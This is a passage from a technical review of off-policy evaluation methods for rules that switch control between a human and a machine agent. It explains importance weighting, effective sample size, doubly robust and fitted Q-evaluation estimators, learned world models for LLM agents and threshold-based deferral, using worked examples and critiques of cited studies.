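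The formula uses only the weights, so one can calculate it before looking at any results, but it can't account for how the results vary with the weights. With 121 evenly weighted points and a success rate of 89.6%, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points. The self-normalised estimator's standard error is lower, at 1.9, because its heaviest weights fall on routine points, where staff nearly always succeed. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula's derivation uses so many approximations that the result is hard to defend as even a reasonable estimate of the quantity it stands for.

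The effective sample size is more dangerous when it overstates how much data there is. It is at least 1 whenever any run has a positive weight, even if the log is useless for evaluating the new rule. It can also be too high because the log happens to contain none of the rare runs with enormous weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) finds it highly unreliable for raw weights when the largest weights have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are too common for the variance to stabilize.

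For single decisions, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) proved in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that no estimator can improve on reweighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case, unless one can reliably predict outcomes from the recorded features. The worst-case squared error grows with the average squared weight and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of cases.

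### Twenty coin tosses

Suppose a coin toss picks the controller at each of 20 decision points, while the target rule makes a fixed choice at each one. All 20 tosses match the rule in about one of every 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 logged runs. A matching run gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other run gets zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes all the samples that don't match as "effectively discarded". A log of 10,000 runs would probably contain no matches.

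Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the squared error of the per-decision estimator can double with each added step. Self-normalising doesn't remove the problem, because the number of runs needed to reduce the self-normalised estimator's error by a constant factor can grow just as fast.

However, a long run need not have a large weight, because the weight depends on how far the two rules differ. Suppose the target rule defers at three of the 20 points and leaves the other 17 to the coin. The factors at those 17 points are all 1, so the weight is 2³ = 8 for one run in eight and zero for the rest, and about 1,250 of 10,000 runs match. The result is similar if the logging rule makes the target's choice 90% of the time at every point. About 12% of runs then match at all 20 points, each with a weight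 of 8.2. A log is therefore much better for evaluating small changes to a switching rule than for evaluating a complete replacement.

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's support bot, which chose between answering and asking a clarifying question. Training new policies to stay close to the old one raised the effective sample size as much as fivefold, with little effect on the average reward.

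Weights can fail on short runs too. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment for 44,894 stroke patients with just two decisions each. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the full sample, or about 94 patients, and Rhee ruled out weighting. Doctors had chosen the rarest of the six treatments for only 1.7% of patients. Under a policy that always picked it, those patients would each get a weight of roughly 59 after a single decision. Weights stay smaller when the choice is between two controllers, provided the logging rule used both reasonably often.

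With long runs and many possible actions, the effective sample size may be tiny. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for their method, which uses a language model to propose treatments. For a policy that chose treatments at random, it was 1.0, and one patient had 494 of the 500 units of weight. They note that this measure doesn't apply to their main estimate, which relies on a fitted model of outcomes.

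### Capping, softening and longer turns

Analysts often cap large weights (*clipping*), which reduces variance but adds bias. If we cap the weights in the support log at 5, each routine point that staff took counts as five instead of ten. Tangled points then have too large a share of the total, and the self-normalised estimate for all-human control falls from 89.6% to 84.7%. Lee et al. capped the ratio at each step. The cap affected 47% of steps, but the effective sample size was still below two. Karampatziakis and colleagues call capping a temporary fix and recommend changing how the system explores, so that it randomises among plausible choices.

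Another remedy is to *soften* the target rule, giving the choices it rejects a small probability so that no run gets a weight of zero. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as common in healthcare research. In the coin-toss example, if the softened rule makes its preferred choice 80% of the time, the number of logged runs needed for each effective one falls from about a million to about 469. But the softened rule departs from the original at an average of four of the 20 points in a run, and the estimate is of the softened rule's value, even though people may not want to use that rule.

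A more useful approach is to switch less often. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a way of acting that, once chosen, continues for several steps, such as giving the human control for a stretch of a conversation. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill show that the worst-case growth over H steps falls from 2ᴴ to 2^(H/J) if every option lasts at least J steps and the two rules differ only in which options they choose. If whoever takes control keeps it for five steps, a 20-step run contains four choices instead of 20, and the largest weight in the coin-toss example falls from 1,048,576 to 16.

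Both rules have to work this way when the data are collected and when the new rule is in use. If the logging rule tossed a coin at every step and a human kept control five times in a row, that stretch had probability 1/32. An analyst who treats it as one choice with probability 1/2 will get the weight wrong. The analyst also can't use a log where control stays put for five steps to tell how a rule that takes control back after two would have performed.

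In a test on a simulated taxi that can't observe its location with certainty, the squared error was about ten times smaller with options of several steps than with single steps. The paper also shows how to split a run in two. When the taxi picks up a passenger, its probability of being at each of the four pick-up points is the same whichever rule it has followed, so the journeys before and after the pick-up can be weighted separately. Similarly, if the way one conversation goes doesn't affect the next customer in a queue, we should weight each conversation separately instead of multiplying the factors over a whole shift.

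Liu and colleagues analyse another method, which replaces the product of factors with a ratio of how often the two rules reach each state and action. In favourable cases, its variance grows with the square of the run's length instead of exponentially. But it requires estimating those frequencies, and the recorded state must contain everything relevant about the past.

### When nobody recorded the switching probabilities

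If staff step in whenever they like, the analyst has to estimate the probability of a takeover from the log. This can be more accurate than using the true probability. In the earlier example, staff happened to get 91 of the 800 routine points, and the true takeover probability of 0.1 led to the impossible estimate of 1,003. The observed rate is 91/800 = 0.11375, which gives 88.27/0.11375 + 120 = 896, the correct answer. Using the observed rate corrects for the surplus of routine takeovers in this log.

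Hanna, Niekum and Stone (*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, 2018) found that estimating the logging rule's probabilities often reduces error in sequential problems, provided the estimate comes from the same data as the results. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, 2025) explained why. They proved that, for the ordinary and per-decision estimators, including more history in the estimated probabilities lowers the variance in large logs, even if the logging rule ignored that history. Including more history also increases bias in small logs, such as those with a few hundred conversations.

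Reweighting assumes that the model of who takes over is roughly right. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent moving around a map for 15 steps. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%. Small errors multiply across steps, so if the true probability of a takeover is 0.50 and the model gives 0.55, the weight is 9% too small after one step and 61% too small after ten. Self-normalising removes this error only if it is the same for every run.

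The model must therefore be *calibrated*, so that takeovers happen in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance. Picking the likelier controller correctly isn't enough. Raghu and colleagues compared ways of predicting doctors' treatment of sepsis patients and found that a simple method, which looks up similar past patients, was better calibrated than a neural network, especially for the sickest patients. Their benchmark for calibration also looked up similar patients, which may have favoured the simple method. But the simple method also had a lower mean squared error (2.48 against 4.04) when they used one half of the data to estimate the value of treatment in the other half.

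Software that records the probabilities of its own choices avoids these problems if it records them correctly. Karampatziakis and colleagues warn against letting later rules override a logged choice, because that makes the correct probability of the final decision much harder to work out. Their bot also always transferred customers who asked for a human, without exploring alternatives. For those requests, the log can only evaluate target rules that also always transfer the customer.

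### Logs from several switching rules

Suppose a company changed its switching rule, and staff took 10% of routine points in the month before the change and 90% in the month after, with equal numbers of points in each. To evaluate all-human control, we can pool the months and use the average takeover probability, 0.5, which gives every human decision at a routine point a weight of 2. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, call this average the marginal logging policy. Pooling is better than weighting the first month's human decisions by 10 and the second month's by 1.11, then averaging the two estimates.

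Pooling also relaxes the overlap condition, since a choice needs to have been possible in only one of the logs. Kallus and colleagues show that knowing which rule produced each record does not lower the best achievable variance. The estimator that achieves this variance combines the pooled weights with a model of outcomes. The method assumes that the cases were alike in every log. If the second month included the Christmas returns, pooling would confuse the effect of the rule with that of the season.

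Their main results concern single decisions. For a run, the denominator of the weight should be the average of its whole-run probabilities under the different rules, not the product of step-by-step averages. Suppose one rule always used the machine, another always used a human, and each governed half the runs. The step-by-step averages are all 0.5, which suggests that the log covers every target rule. But the pool has no run in which a human takes the first step and the machine the second, so it can't be used to estimate how such a rule would have performed without further assumptions about the agents and the environment.

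### Logs in which humans did everything

Before a machine is introduced, every switching probability is 1 for the human and 0 for the machine, so the weights in the cancellation result are useless. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, show what one can still do when each case involves a single decision. Let g(x) be the probability that the new rule gives case x to a human, C(x) the cost of the human's time, m(a | x) the probability that the machine takes action a, and q(a | x) the same for the humans in the log. The estimated value of the rule is the average over logged cases of

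g(x) · (r − C(x)) + (1 − g(x)) · [m(a | x) / q(a | x)] · r

where r is the recorded reward. The first part needs no weights, because humans really did handle all the cases. The second treats a human's action as a trial of what the machine would have done.

For example, suppose staff handled 100 complicated refunds. They split the payment in 80 cases, of which 52 succeeded, and refunded everything to the credit card in 20, of which 8 succeeded. The human success rate is 60%. For a machine that always refunds to the credit card, each of those 20 cases gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the machine's estimated success rate is 5 × 8 / 100 = 40%.

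The method therefore needs the human's action probabilities, which we could ignore under the cancellation result. It also assumes that a refund works equally well whoever makes it, and that staff didn't choose the credit card for reasons missing from the log. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, an earlier version by the same group (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues), estimated the humans' probabilities with a random forest and capped the weights at 10.

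Reweighting also runs into difficulty when experts always do the same thing in certain cases. In the 2023 paper's example, an airline never offers twice the fare to a passenger with a minor delay. If the machine would make that offer, no logged case shows the result, and the weighted sum in effect counts the offer's reward as zero. When rewards can't be negative, this understates the machine's value and makes deferral look better than it is.

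For problems with two actions and two outcomes, the paper's remedy is to assume that an action experts never chose would have turned out badly. That may be a sensible way to train a cautious system, but using the assumption as evidence that the experts were right would be circular.

The formula covers only single decisions. In a longer run, we would have to multiply the ratios of action probabilities across all the machine's steps, and the log would still omit the effects of switching.

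### A health coach with seven users

The pilot in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* shows what can be done with a small log from a deployed system. Seven students held 23 sessions with an AI health coach, totaling 350 turns, and rated 280 of the turns. The statistical problem is the same as for switching policies, although the coach chose tools, such as web search, and a concise or detailed style rather than a human or machine controller.

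Ozolcer and Bae fitted a model to each kind of choice, multiplied the two probability ratios and capped the result at 50. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights. The average calibration error was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. The published diagnostics don't include the effective sample size, and a low capping rate is no substitute for it, because weights as large as 30 or 40 would not be capped.

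A policy of always using a tool had the highest total reward, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both the unweighted objective measure and user satisfaction. It scored higher only in the total, which weights users by health literacy and uses a different combination of estimators. The study also reports that heavy tool use harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but this is at most a hypothesis to test, because the study divides seven people into four types.

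The paper rightly does not treat these turn-by-turn estimates as values for whole conversations. Tool use in the log peaked at 70% between turns 5 and 10 and dropped to 26% after turn 15. A coach that always used a tool would reach turn 15 with a history that few logged conversations resemble, and weights for single turns don't correct for this. Evaluating whole conversations would require multiplying the ratios over about 15 turns. If the logged coach had used a tool half the time, only one session in 32,768 would match the policy of always using one, and the log has 23 sessions.

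## What do models of the two agents and the environment add?

Weighting by controller wastes much of a log. To evaluate all-human control, it gives zero weight to every step the machine controlled, even though those steps may show how customers respond to a refund. If customers respond the same way whoever orders the refund, we can use the machine's refunds to learn how they would respond to a human's. We can also use human-controlled steps to learn how the environment would respond to actions the machine might take.

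This requires the controller to affect the future only through the recorded action. Saito and Joachims (2022) call this condition "no direct effect" in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*. Their motivating example is recommender systems, where the choice is a film or a product and the log includes a description of it, such as its genre. Their results apply to switching if we treat the controller as the choice and the recorded action as its description.

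### Counting in two layers

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* treats the controller's choice of action and the environment's response as two layers of each step. We can estimate both from counts:

p̂(a | s, d) = N(s, d, a) / N(s, d)

p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, d, a) is the number of logged steps at which controller d picked action a in state s, and the other counts are defined the same way. The controller doesn't appear in the second fraction, so it uses steps from both agents.

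The *plug-in estimator* treats these fractions as the true probabilities and works backward:

1. At the last decision point, find the average result of each action in each state. Average these over the actions that each agent tends to pick, which gives the expected result of putting that agent in control.
2. The value of a state is the expected result for the agent that the target rule would choose there.
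3. Move back one decision point. The expected result of an action is now its immediate result plus the average value of the states it can lead to. Repeat until the start of the run.

In the earlier two-step example, the second point was tangled after 50% of the machine's first steps and 25% of the human's. Suppose this difference comes entirely from how carefully the first reply was written. A careful reply leads to a tangle 10% of the time and a hasty one 60% of the time. The machine writes careful replies 20% of the time and the human 70%. If the human took the first step in 100 of 1,000 logged conversations, the logs contain about 70 careful replies from the human and 180 from the machine. An estimate that uses both agents' replies puts the tangle rate after a human's first step at 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 25%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The 100 human steps alone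 would give the same estimate with a standard error of 4.3 points.

With a model, we can also estimate what would happen if the agents changed. If training raised the share of careful human replies to 90%, tangles would fall to 15%, and a human followed by the machine would succeed 78% of the time instead of 70%. We can't estimate this effect with switching weights, because the probabilities of taking control stay the same.

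Splitting a step into two layers does not always make learning easier. With two controllers and fifty possible actions, treating the step as a whole means estimating two responses in each state, while modeling the environment separately means estimating fifty. When there are more actions than agents, the paper's worst-case bound on the performance lost while learning a good rule is worse than a standard algorithm's. The method helps a lot when several teams work in similar environments, because they can share one model of the environment and need separate models only for each person's behavior.

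When the counts include no human-controlled steps for a state, the paper's algorithm starts by assuming that the human is equally likely to pick any action. This does little harm in an algorithm that keeps collecting data, but an evaluation that used the same default would be relying on a guess.

### Weighting the action instead of the controller

The same condition gives smaller importance weights. Under target rule π, the probability of action a in state s is Σ_d π(d | s) · p(a | s, d), which adds up the ways either agent could have come to take it. The environment's responses cancel as before, so the weight for a run is

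w = Πₜ [Σ_d π(d | sₜ) · p(aₜ | sₜ, d)] / [Σ_d μ(d | sₜ) · p(aₜ | sₜ, d)]

Suppose that in some state the human picks "refund" with probability 0.8 and the machine with probability 0.9. The logging rule defers to the human with probability 0.1, and the target rule always does. Refunds make up 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 89% of the log but would make up 80% under the target rule. Each refund therefore gets a weight of 0.80/0.89 = 0.90, and every other action gets 0.20/0.11 = 1.82.

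| Logged step | Share of log | Controller-level weight | Action-level weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, refund | 8% | 10 | 0.90 |
| Human, other action | 2% | 10 | 1.82 |
| Machine, refund | 81% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Machine, other action | 9% | 0 | 1.82 |

If refunds succeed 70% of the time and other actions 50%, both kinds of weight give the correct success rate for all-human control, 66%. But with 1,000 logged steps, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points for controller-level weights (4.7 if we self-normalise them) and 1.6 for action-level weights. Estimating all the action probabilities from the log raises the action-level error only to about 1.7. An experiment that gave humans control of 1,000 new cases would have a standard error of 1.5, which is only slightly lower.

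Action-level weights also need less overlap. Even if the logging rule had never deferred to the human, we could weight the machine's refunds by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 and its other actions by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and still get 66%. We would need the human's action probabilities from another source, such as records from before the machine was in use. The earlier method for human-only logs similarly uses human actions to evaluate the machine.

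The advantage grows with the length of the run. If the same probabilities held at 20 decision points, humans would control every step in only one logged run in 10²⁰, but the effective sample size of the action-level weights would still be about a fifth of the number of logged runs. Liu and colleagues' 2019 analysis of long runs shows why this helps. Replacing a whole run's weight with its average, given the recorded facts that determine the result, never increases the variance. This guarantee doesn't hold if we apply a different average at each step, because the errors at different steps may be correlated.

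### What a recorded action can miss

Suppose customers like the way staff explain a refund, so human refunds succeed 80% of the time while the machine's still succeed 70%. All-human control would now succeed 74% of the time, but action-level weights give an estimate of 66.7%. Most refunds in the log are the machine's, so the estimate for human control is based mostly on the machine's refund results. Controller-level weights would still give the correct 74%.

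Saito and Joachims derive a formula in which this bias depends on the size of the direct effect, how far the two rules differ, and how hard it is to tell from the action who took it. The last factor creates a trade-off in how to describe actions. The full text of every reply captures more of what matters to the customer, but it may also reveal who wrote it. A reply that only a human would write gets a weight of 10, the same as at the controller level, so we gain nothing. If the log has only the label "refund", the weights are small, but the label leaves out the explanation. Saito and Joachims recommend sometimes dropping less relevant details on purpose, accepting some bias for a larger reduction in variance.

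Costs of control violate the condition by definition, because staff time depends on who acts and not on what they do. We should therefore use action-level weights only for the task outcome, and calculate the staffing and handover costs from the target rule's choices.

If the switching rule depends on the previous controller, the plug-in estimator can treat the state and the previous controller as a pair, as *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* does, without changing the counts for the environment. If people act differently just after taking over, those steps need their own counts of human actions. The weights no longer split into one factor per step, so we have to add up the probabilities of all the possible sequences of controllers before taking the ratio. For example, suppose a coin toss gives one agent control of the whole run, and the human refunds 10% of the time and the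 machine 90%. Two refunds in a row have probability (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 41%, but multiplying the average for each step gives 25%.

Sometimes the log doesn't record what the human did. It may show that a driver took the wheel but not how she steered, or that a customer moved to a phone call that nobody transcribed. We then can't tell which of the machine's steps resemble the human's. We can only treat "human" as a single action with its own average response, so we are again working at the controller level.

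Wrong records do less obvious damage by making the two agents look more alike than they are. If one action in ten in the refund log has the wrong label, nearly half of the steps labelled "other" are really refunds. The apparent difference in success between refunds and other actions then shrinks from 20 points to about 10, and the machine's apparent lead over the human shrinks from 2 points to 0.8.

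Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, use what happens next as a second clue to the true action. A customer who replies "thanks, I can see the money" probably got a refund, whatever the form says. They prove that the value of a rule can be recovered under these conditions:

- Every action the target rule would take also occurs in the data.
- The true action affects the record, the reward and the next state.
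- The record is more informative than a random guess.
- Given the state and the true action, the record, the reward and the next state are independent of one another.

Staff who fill in the form after seeing how a conversation ended would probably violate the last condition. The method also becomes unstable in states where the action hardly affects what happens next, because the action is then hard to infer from what follows.

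In simulations with 50 runs of 50 steps and between 5% and 30% of actions misrecorded, all five standard methods were biased, while the new estimator's results were centred on the true value. Its 95% confidence intervals contained that value 91% to 98% of the time. The group also evaluated three policies for giving fluids to 500 sepsis patients, scoring them by organ failure (lower is better). A standard estimator gave the policies similar scores, from 66.3 to 67.2, with overlapping intervals. The new one gave 62.1 for always giving fluids and 68.6 for never giving them. This shows that the correction can change a conclusion, but nobody knows how many of the treatment records were wrong, so it doesn't establish that the new conclusion is right.

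### Fitted Q-evaluation

Counting only works if the same states recur. Long conversations seldom do, so analysts fit a regression that predicts results in states similar to those in the log. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way of doing this called *fitted Q-evaluation*. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) writes it out for runs of fixed length. For a switching rule, it works like this:

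1. Fit a regression that predicts the result of the last step from the state and the controller.
2. For each logged step before that, look up the next state that actually occurred. Use the regression to predict the result from there if the target rule picked the controller, and add the immediate result of the logged step.
3. Fit a new regression to these totals, and repeat back to the first step.

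The best rule in the two-step example uses a human at step 1, and uses one at step 2 only if the second point is tangled. The first regression gives success rates of 90% for the machine at routine points and 65% for the human at tangled ones. We replace the actual result of each run that a human began with 0.90 or 0.65, depending on its second point. Three quarters of these runs have a routine second point, so the average is 83.75%, which matches the g-formula. This average includes every run that a human began, even those in which the rule would have chosen a different agent for step 2.

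The method uses no weights, so it avoids the problem of enormous ones. It also needs no switching probabilities, and it uses the next states in the log instead of predicting every possible one. It can share information between agents if we fit the regression to actions instead of controllers and then average over the actions each agent tends to take. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that, with linear regression, the method is equivalent to a plug-in estimate.

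However, fitted Q-evaluation does not protect against bad extrapolation. If humans rarely handled routine points, the regression will still predict how they would do there, and step 2 will pass any error back to every earlier time step. Its record in tests is mixed. Le and colleagues found that it beat other popular methods, and *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) cites a benchmark in which it also came first. But in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the average correlation between its estimates and the true results was 0.01 over 32 tasks with 20 policies each. A penalty on extrapolated values raised that to 0.37. Those tasks had continuous actions, which leave far more room for extrapolation than a choice between two controllers does, provided both controllers appear often in similar states.

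### Using weights to correct a model

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weights to correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from single decisions to runs. In the notation used here, a run's score from step t onward is

Gₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, dₜ))

where ρₜ = π(dₜ | hₜ) / μ(dₜ | hₜ). Q̂ is the model's prediction for the controller who took the step, V̂ is its prediction for the controller that the target rule would choose, and rₜ is the result at that step. We start after the last step, where G is zero, and work back. The part in brackets is the model's error, the difference between what happened and what it predicted.

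In the refund log, staff handled 100 of 1,000 steps and succeeded at 66. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a human success rate of 60%. Staff succeeded at six more steps than it predicted. Each staff step has a weight of 10, so we add 6 × 10/1,000 = 6 percentage points to the model's prediction and get the correct 66%.

Suppose we also get the weights wrong, because we think staff took over 20% of the time when they took over 10% of the time. Each weight is then 5, the correction is only 3 points, and the estimate is 63%. If the model had correctly predicted 66%, its errors would average zero and the wrong weights would not bias the estimate. So in a large log, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors.

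When software has logged the switching probabilities, the weights are already correct, and the model only reduces noise. The rule discussed earlier starts with a human and uses one at step 2 only for tangles. If coin tosses chose both controllers in the log, ordinary weighting gives a run a score of 4 when it matches the rule and succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust estimator gives 0.84 to a run that the machine began, and 1.36 to a successful matching run whose second point is routine. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls from 5.1 to 2.3 percentage points. Self-normalised weights do about as well on runs this short, but the model becomes more useful when results vary a lot between states.

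The data used to fit the model should be separate from the data used to correct it. Otherwise the model may have partly memorised the results, and its errors will look too small. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log at random. They also prove that even a perfect model removes only the noise that comes from the choice of controller. The randomness in each customer's response remains, and large weights still multiply it. In the 20-coin-toss example, a doubly robust estimate would be the model's prediction with almost no correction, unless the log included a one-in-a-million run, which would change the estimate completely.

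Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) combined action-level weights with a model for single decisions in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*. They proved that the combined estimator is unbiased under weaker assumptions than "no direct effect" and has lower variance than action-level weights alone.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

An early attempt to build a deferral rule from such a model shows how hard these rules are to check. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) starts with a fixed machine policy and records of treatment by experts. Its method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), fits a model of how patients respond at each time step. It then compares deferring now with waiting one more step, accounting for the possibility that it will defer again later.

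The method draws 200 models of the patients that are plausible given the data, and calculates the share in which deferring now gives a better result after subtracting a fixed penalty. It defers if that share exceeds a threshold. This lets it defer before anything has gone wrong, when the machine's next action would make later trouble more likely.

The group tested it in four studies:

- **Synthetic.** The task has eight states, one of them bad, and lasts 15 steps. The effects of the two possible actions swap partway through.
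- **Diabetes.** A simulator models the blood glucose of adolescent patients over 24 hours, while each patient's physiology gradually turns into another's.
- **HIV.** The two case studies use records of 32,960 patients, with 25 drug combinations as the possible actions.

No human clinician took control in any of these studies. The diabetes "clinician" was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with some random actions added. In the HIV studies, deferring meant switching to a course of drugs taken from guidelines or proposed by the group's clinical collaborators. The table gives each policy's value, excluding the penalty for deferral, and the share of steps on which it deferred. Higher values are better, but the scales differ between studies.

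| Policy | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| SLTD, 200 models | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| SLTD, one model | 8.0 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |

SLTD did better than either agent alone in all four studies, although its lead over the expert in the first HIV study was within the margin of error. Using a single model, which ignores uncertainty about how patients respond, made almost no difference in the synthetic and diabetes studies but reduced the value by 37% and 26% in the HIV studies.

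The HIV figures are much weaker evidence than the others. According to the paper's appendix, the group calculated every value by simulating 1,000 runs. They used the true dynamics for the synthetic and diabetes studies, but for HIV they had to use a model fitted to patient data by maximum likelihood. They acknowledge that a biased model may bias the results. The HIV values are therefore plug-in estimates, and their standard errors don't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

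The comparison may also favor the version with 200 models. An average over 200 plausible models is likely to be closer to the maximum-likelihood model than a single random draw is, so the rule built from the average may score better on that model even if it wouldn't help patients more. The published values for SLTD are also somewhat optimistic because they are for the best of the 66 combinations of cost and threshold tried.

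### Learned world models

Counting states and fitting small regressions are of little use when the state is a web page and the action is a sentence. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, instead train a neural network to simulate the environment. The network turns each logged observation into a list of numbers. It learns to generate the list for the next observation from the history and the latest action, using diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it. The agent under evaluation reads the simulated observation and picks an action, the network generates a response, and these steps repeat until the task ends. A separate part of the network predicts the rewards. The average over many simulated runs estimates the agent's value without running the agent in the real environment.

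The group tested this on four benchmarks, which covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For each test, they trained the simulator without any runs from the agent being evaluated. They also made weaker versions of each agent by replacing between a quarter and all of its actions with random ones. They then measured the correlation between the estimated and real rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

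| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Ordinary weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The direct method here predicts results from the state alone, so it can't distinguish an agent from its weaker versions. The group attributes most of the self-normalised weights' success to rounding errors in extremely small numbers.

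The world model clearly did best, but five of the six comparisons rank only five agents each. In one of the household comparisons, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The rankings may also have been fairly easy, since guessing that more random actions lead to worse results would probably get most of them right. A harder comparison pooled ten versions of two different agents, and its correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

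A good ranking also doesn't mean that the estimated values are accurate, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out. One reason to doubt these values is that the simulator steers each response toward futures in which the evaluated agent's later actions are likely, whereas a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the visitor will do next. The steering did improve the rankings. Without it, the correlation in the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

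The poor results for weighting don't apply directly to switching rules, because these tests replaced one language model with another, which made the likelihood ratios span 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When only the switching rule changes, the agents' probabilities cancel in the ratio, and even the 20 coin tosses gave a weight of only about a million.

A world model would also not be enough to evaluate a switching rule, because it doesn't predict what the human would do. The machine is software, so we can run it in the simulation as often as we like. For the human's turns, we would need either a person to respond to thousands of simulated situations or a model of that person's actions. We would have to learn that model from the steps that humans controlled, which may be few.

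## What can be learned when control switched at a fixed threshold?

Many systems hand over to a human whenever a score crosses a cutoff. The score might be a car's estimate of its own uncertainty, or an AI support agent's estimate of its chance of getting a refund wrong. Designers often choose a cutoff that keeps the number of handovers within what their staff can handle. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the common practice of scoring a validation set and picking the cutoff that hands over the desired share of cases.

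When control switched at a fixed threshold, the log has no overlap, meaning that no score was handled by both the human and the machine. Suppose 1,000 support tickets have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more reason to call a human, and staff take every ticket scoring 0.7 or higher. At score k, the machine succeeds with probability 0.95 − 0.5k and staff with probability 0.80 − 0.2k, so staff are better above 0.5. The analyst doesn't know these formulas and wants to estimate how well a cutoff of 0.5 would have performed.

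The new rule's true success rate is 73.8%, compared with 73.2% under the logged cutoff, but reweighting the log can't recover it. The 200 tickets scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 all went to the machine, and the new rule would send them all to staff, so each gets a weight of zero. Staff handled no tickets with similar scores that could stand in for them. The ordinary estimator in effect counts all 200 as failures and gives 60.2%. The self-normalised estimator assumes they would succeed at the same rate as the other 800 and gives 75.2%. A larger log would reduce the variance of both estimates but not their bias.

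A regression will produce an estimate even where there are no data. If we fit a line to staff results above 0.7 and extend it downward, it predicts that staff would succeed at 68% of the 200 tickets, against the machine's 65%. That is correct here. But suppose staff skim tickets that look routine, and would succeed at only 62% of the 200. The log and the prediction would be the same, but lowering the cutoff would lose six successes instead of gaining six. The usual confidence interval doesn't help, because it allows for noise around the line but not for the line bending below 0.7.

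*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) replaces the single prediction with upper and lower bounds by assuming a limit on how fast results can change with the recorded features. Suppose staff success can change by at most 5 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. Staff succeed on 66% of tickets at the cutoff, so they would succeed on between 61% and 71% of the 200 tickets on average. The new cutoff would then change overall success by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. Without any limit, the range would be −13 to +7 points. The bounds reflect the gap in the data, but the analyst has to choose the limit and can't confirm it from the log for scores at which staff never worked.

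### When the machine also answered the deferred cases

Sometimes the missing result is easy to get. Palomba and colleagues give the example of a platform that moderates hate speech by machine and sends some posts to people. Its developers can run the machine on those posts too, without acting on its answers. For each deferred post, the effect of deferring is then 1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the machine was right, and 0 otherwise. The average over the n₁ deferred cases is

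τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ [1{h(xᵢ) = yᵢ} − 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}]

where h is the human's answer, f the machine's and y the correct one. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it isn't.

This needs a correct answer from a source other than the human who handled the case, but no weights, regression or assumption about similar cases. If the moderator's verdict is treated as the correct answer, the moderator is right by definition and the estimated effect can never be negative.

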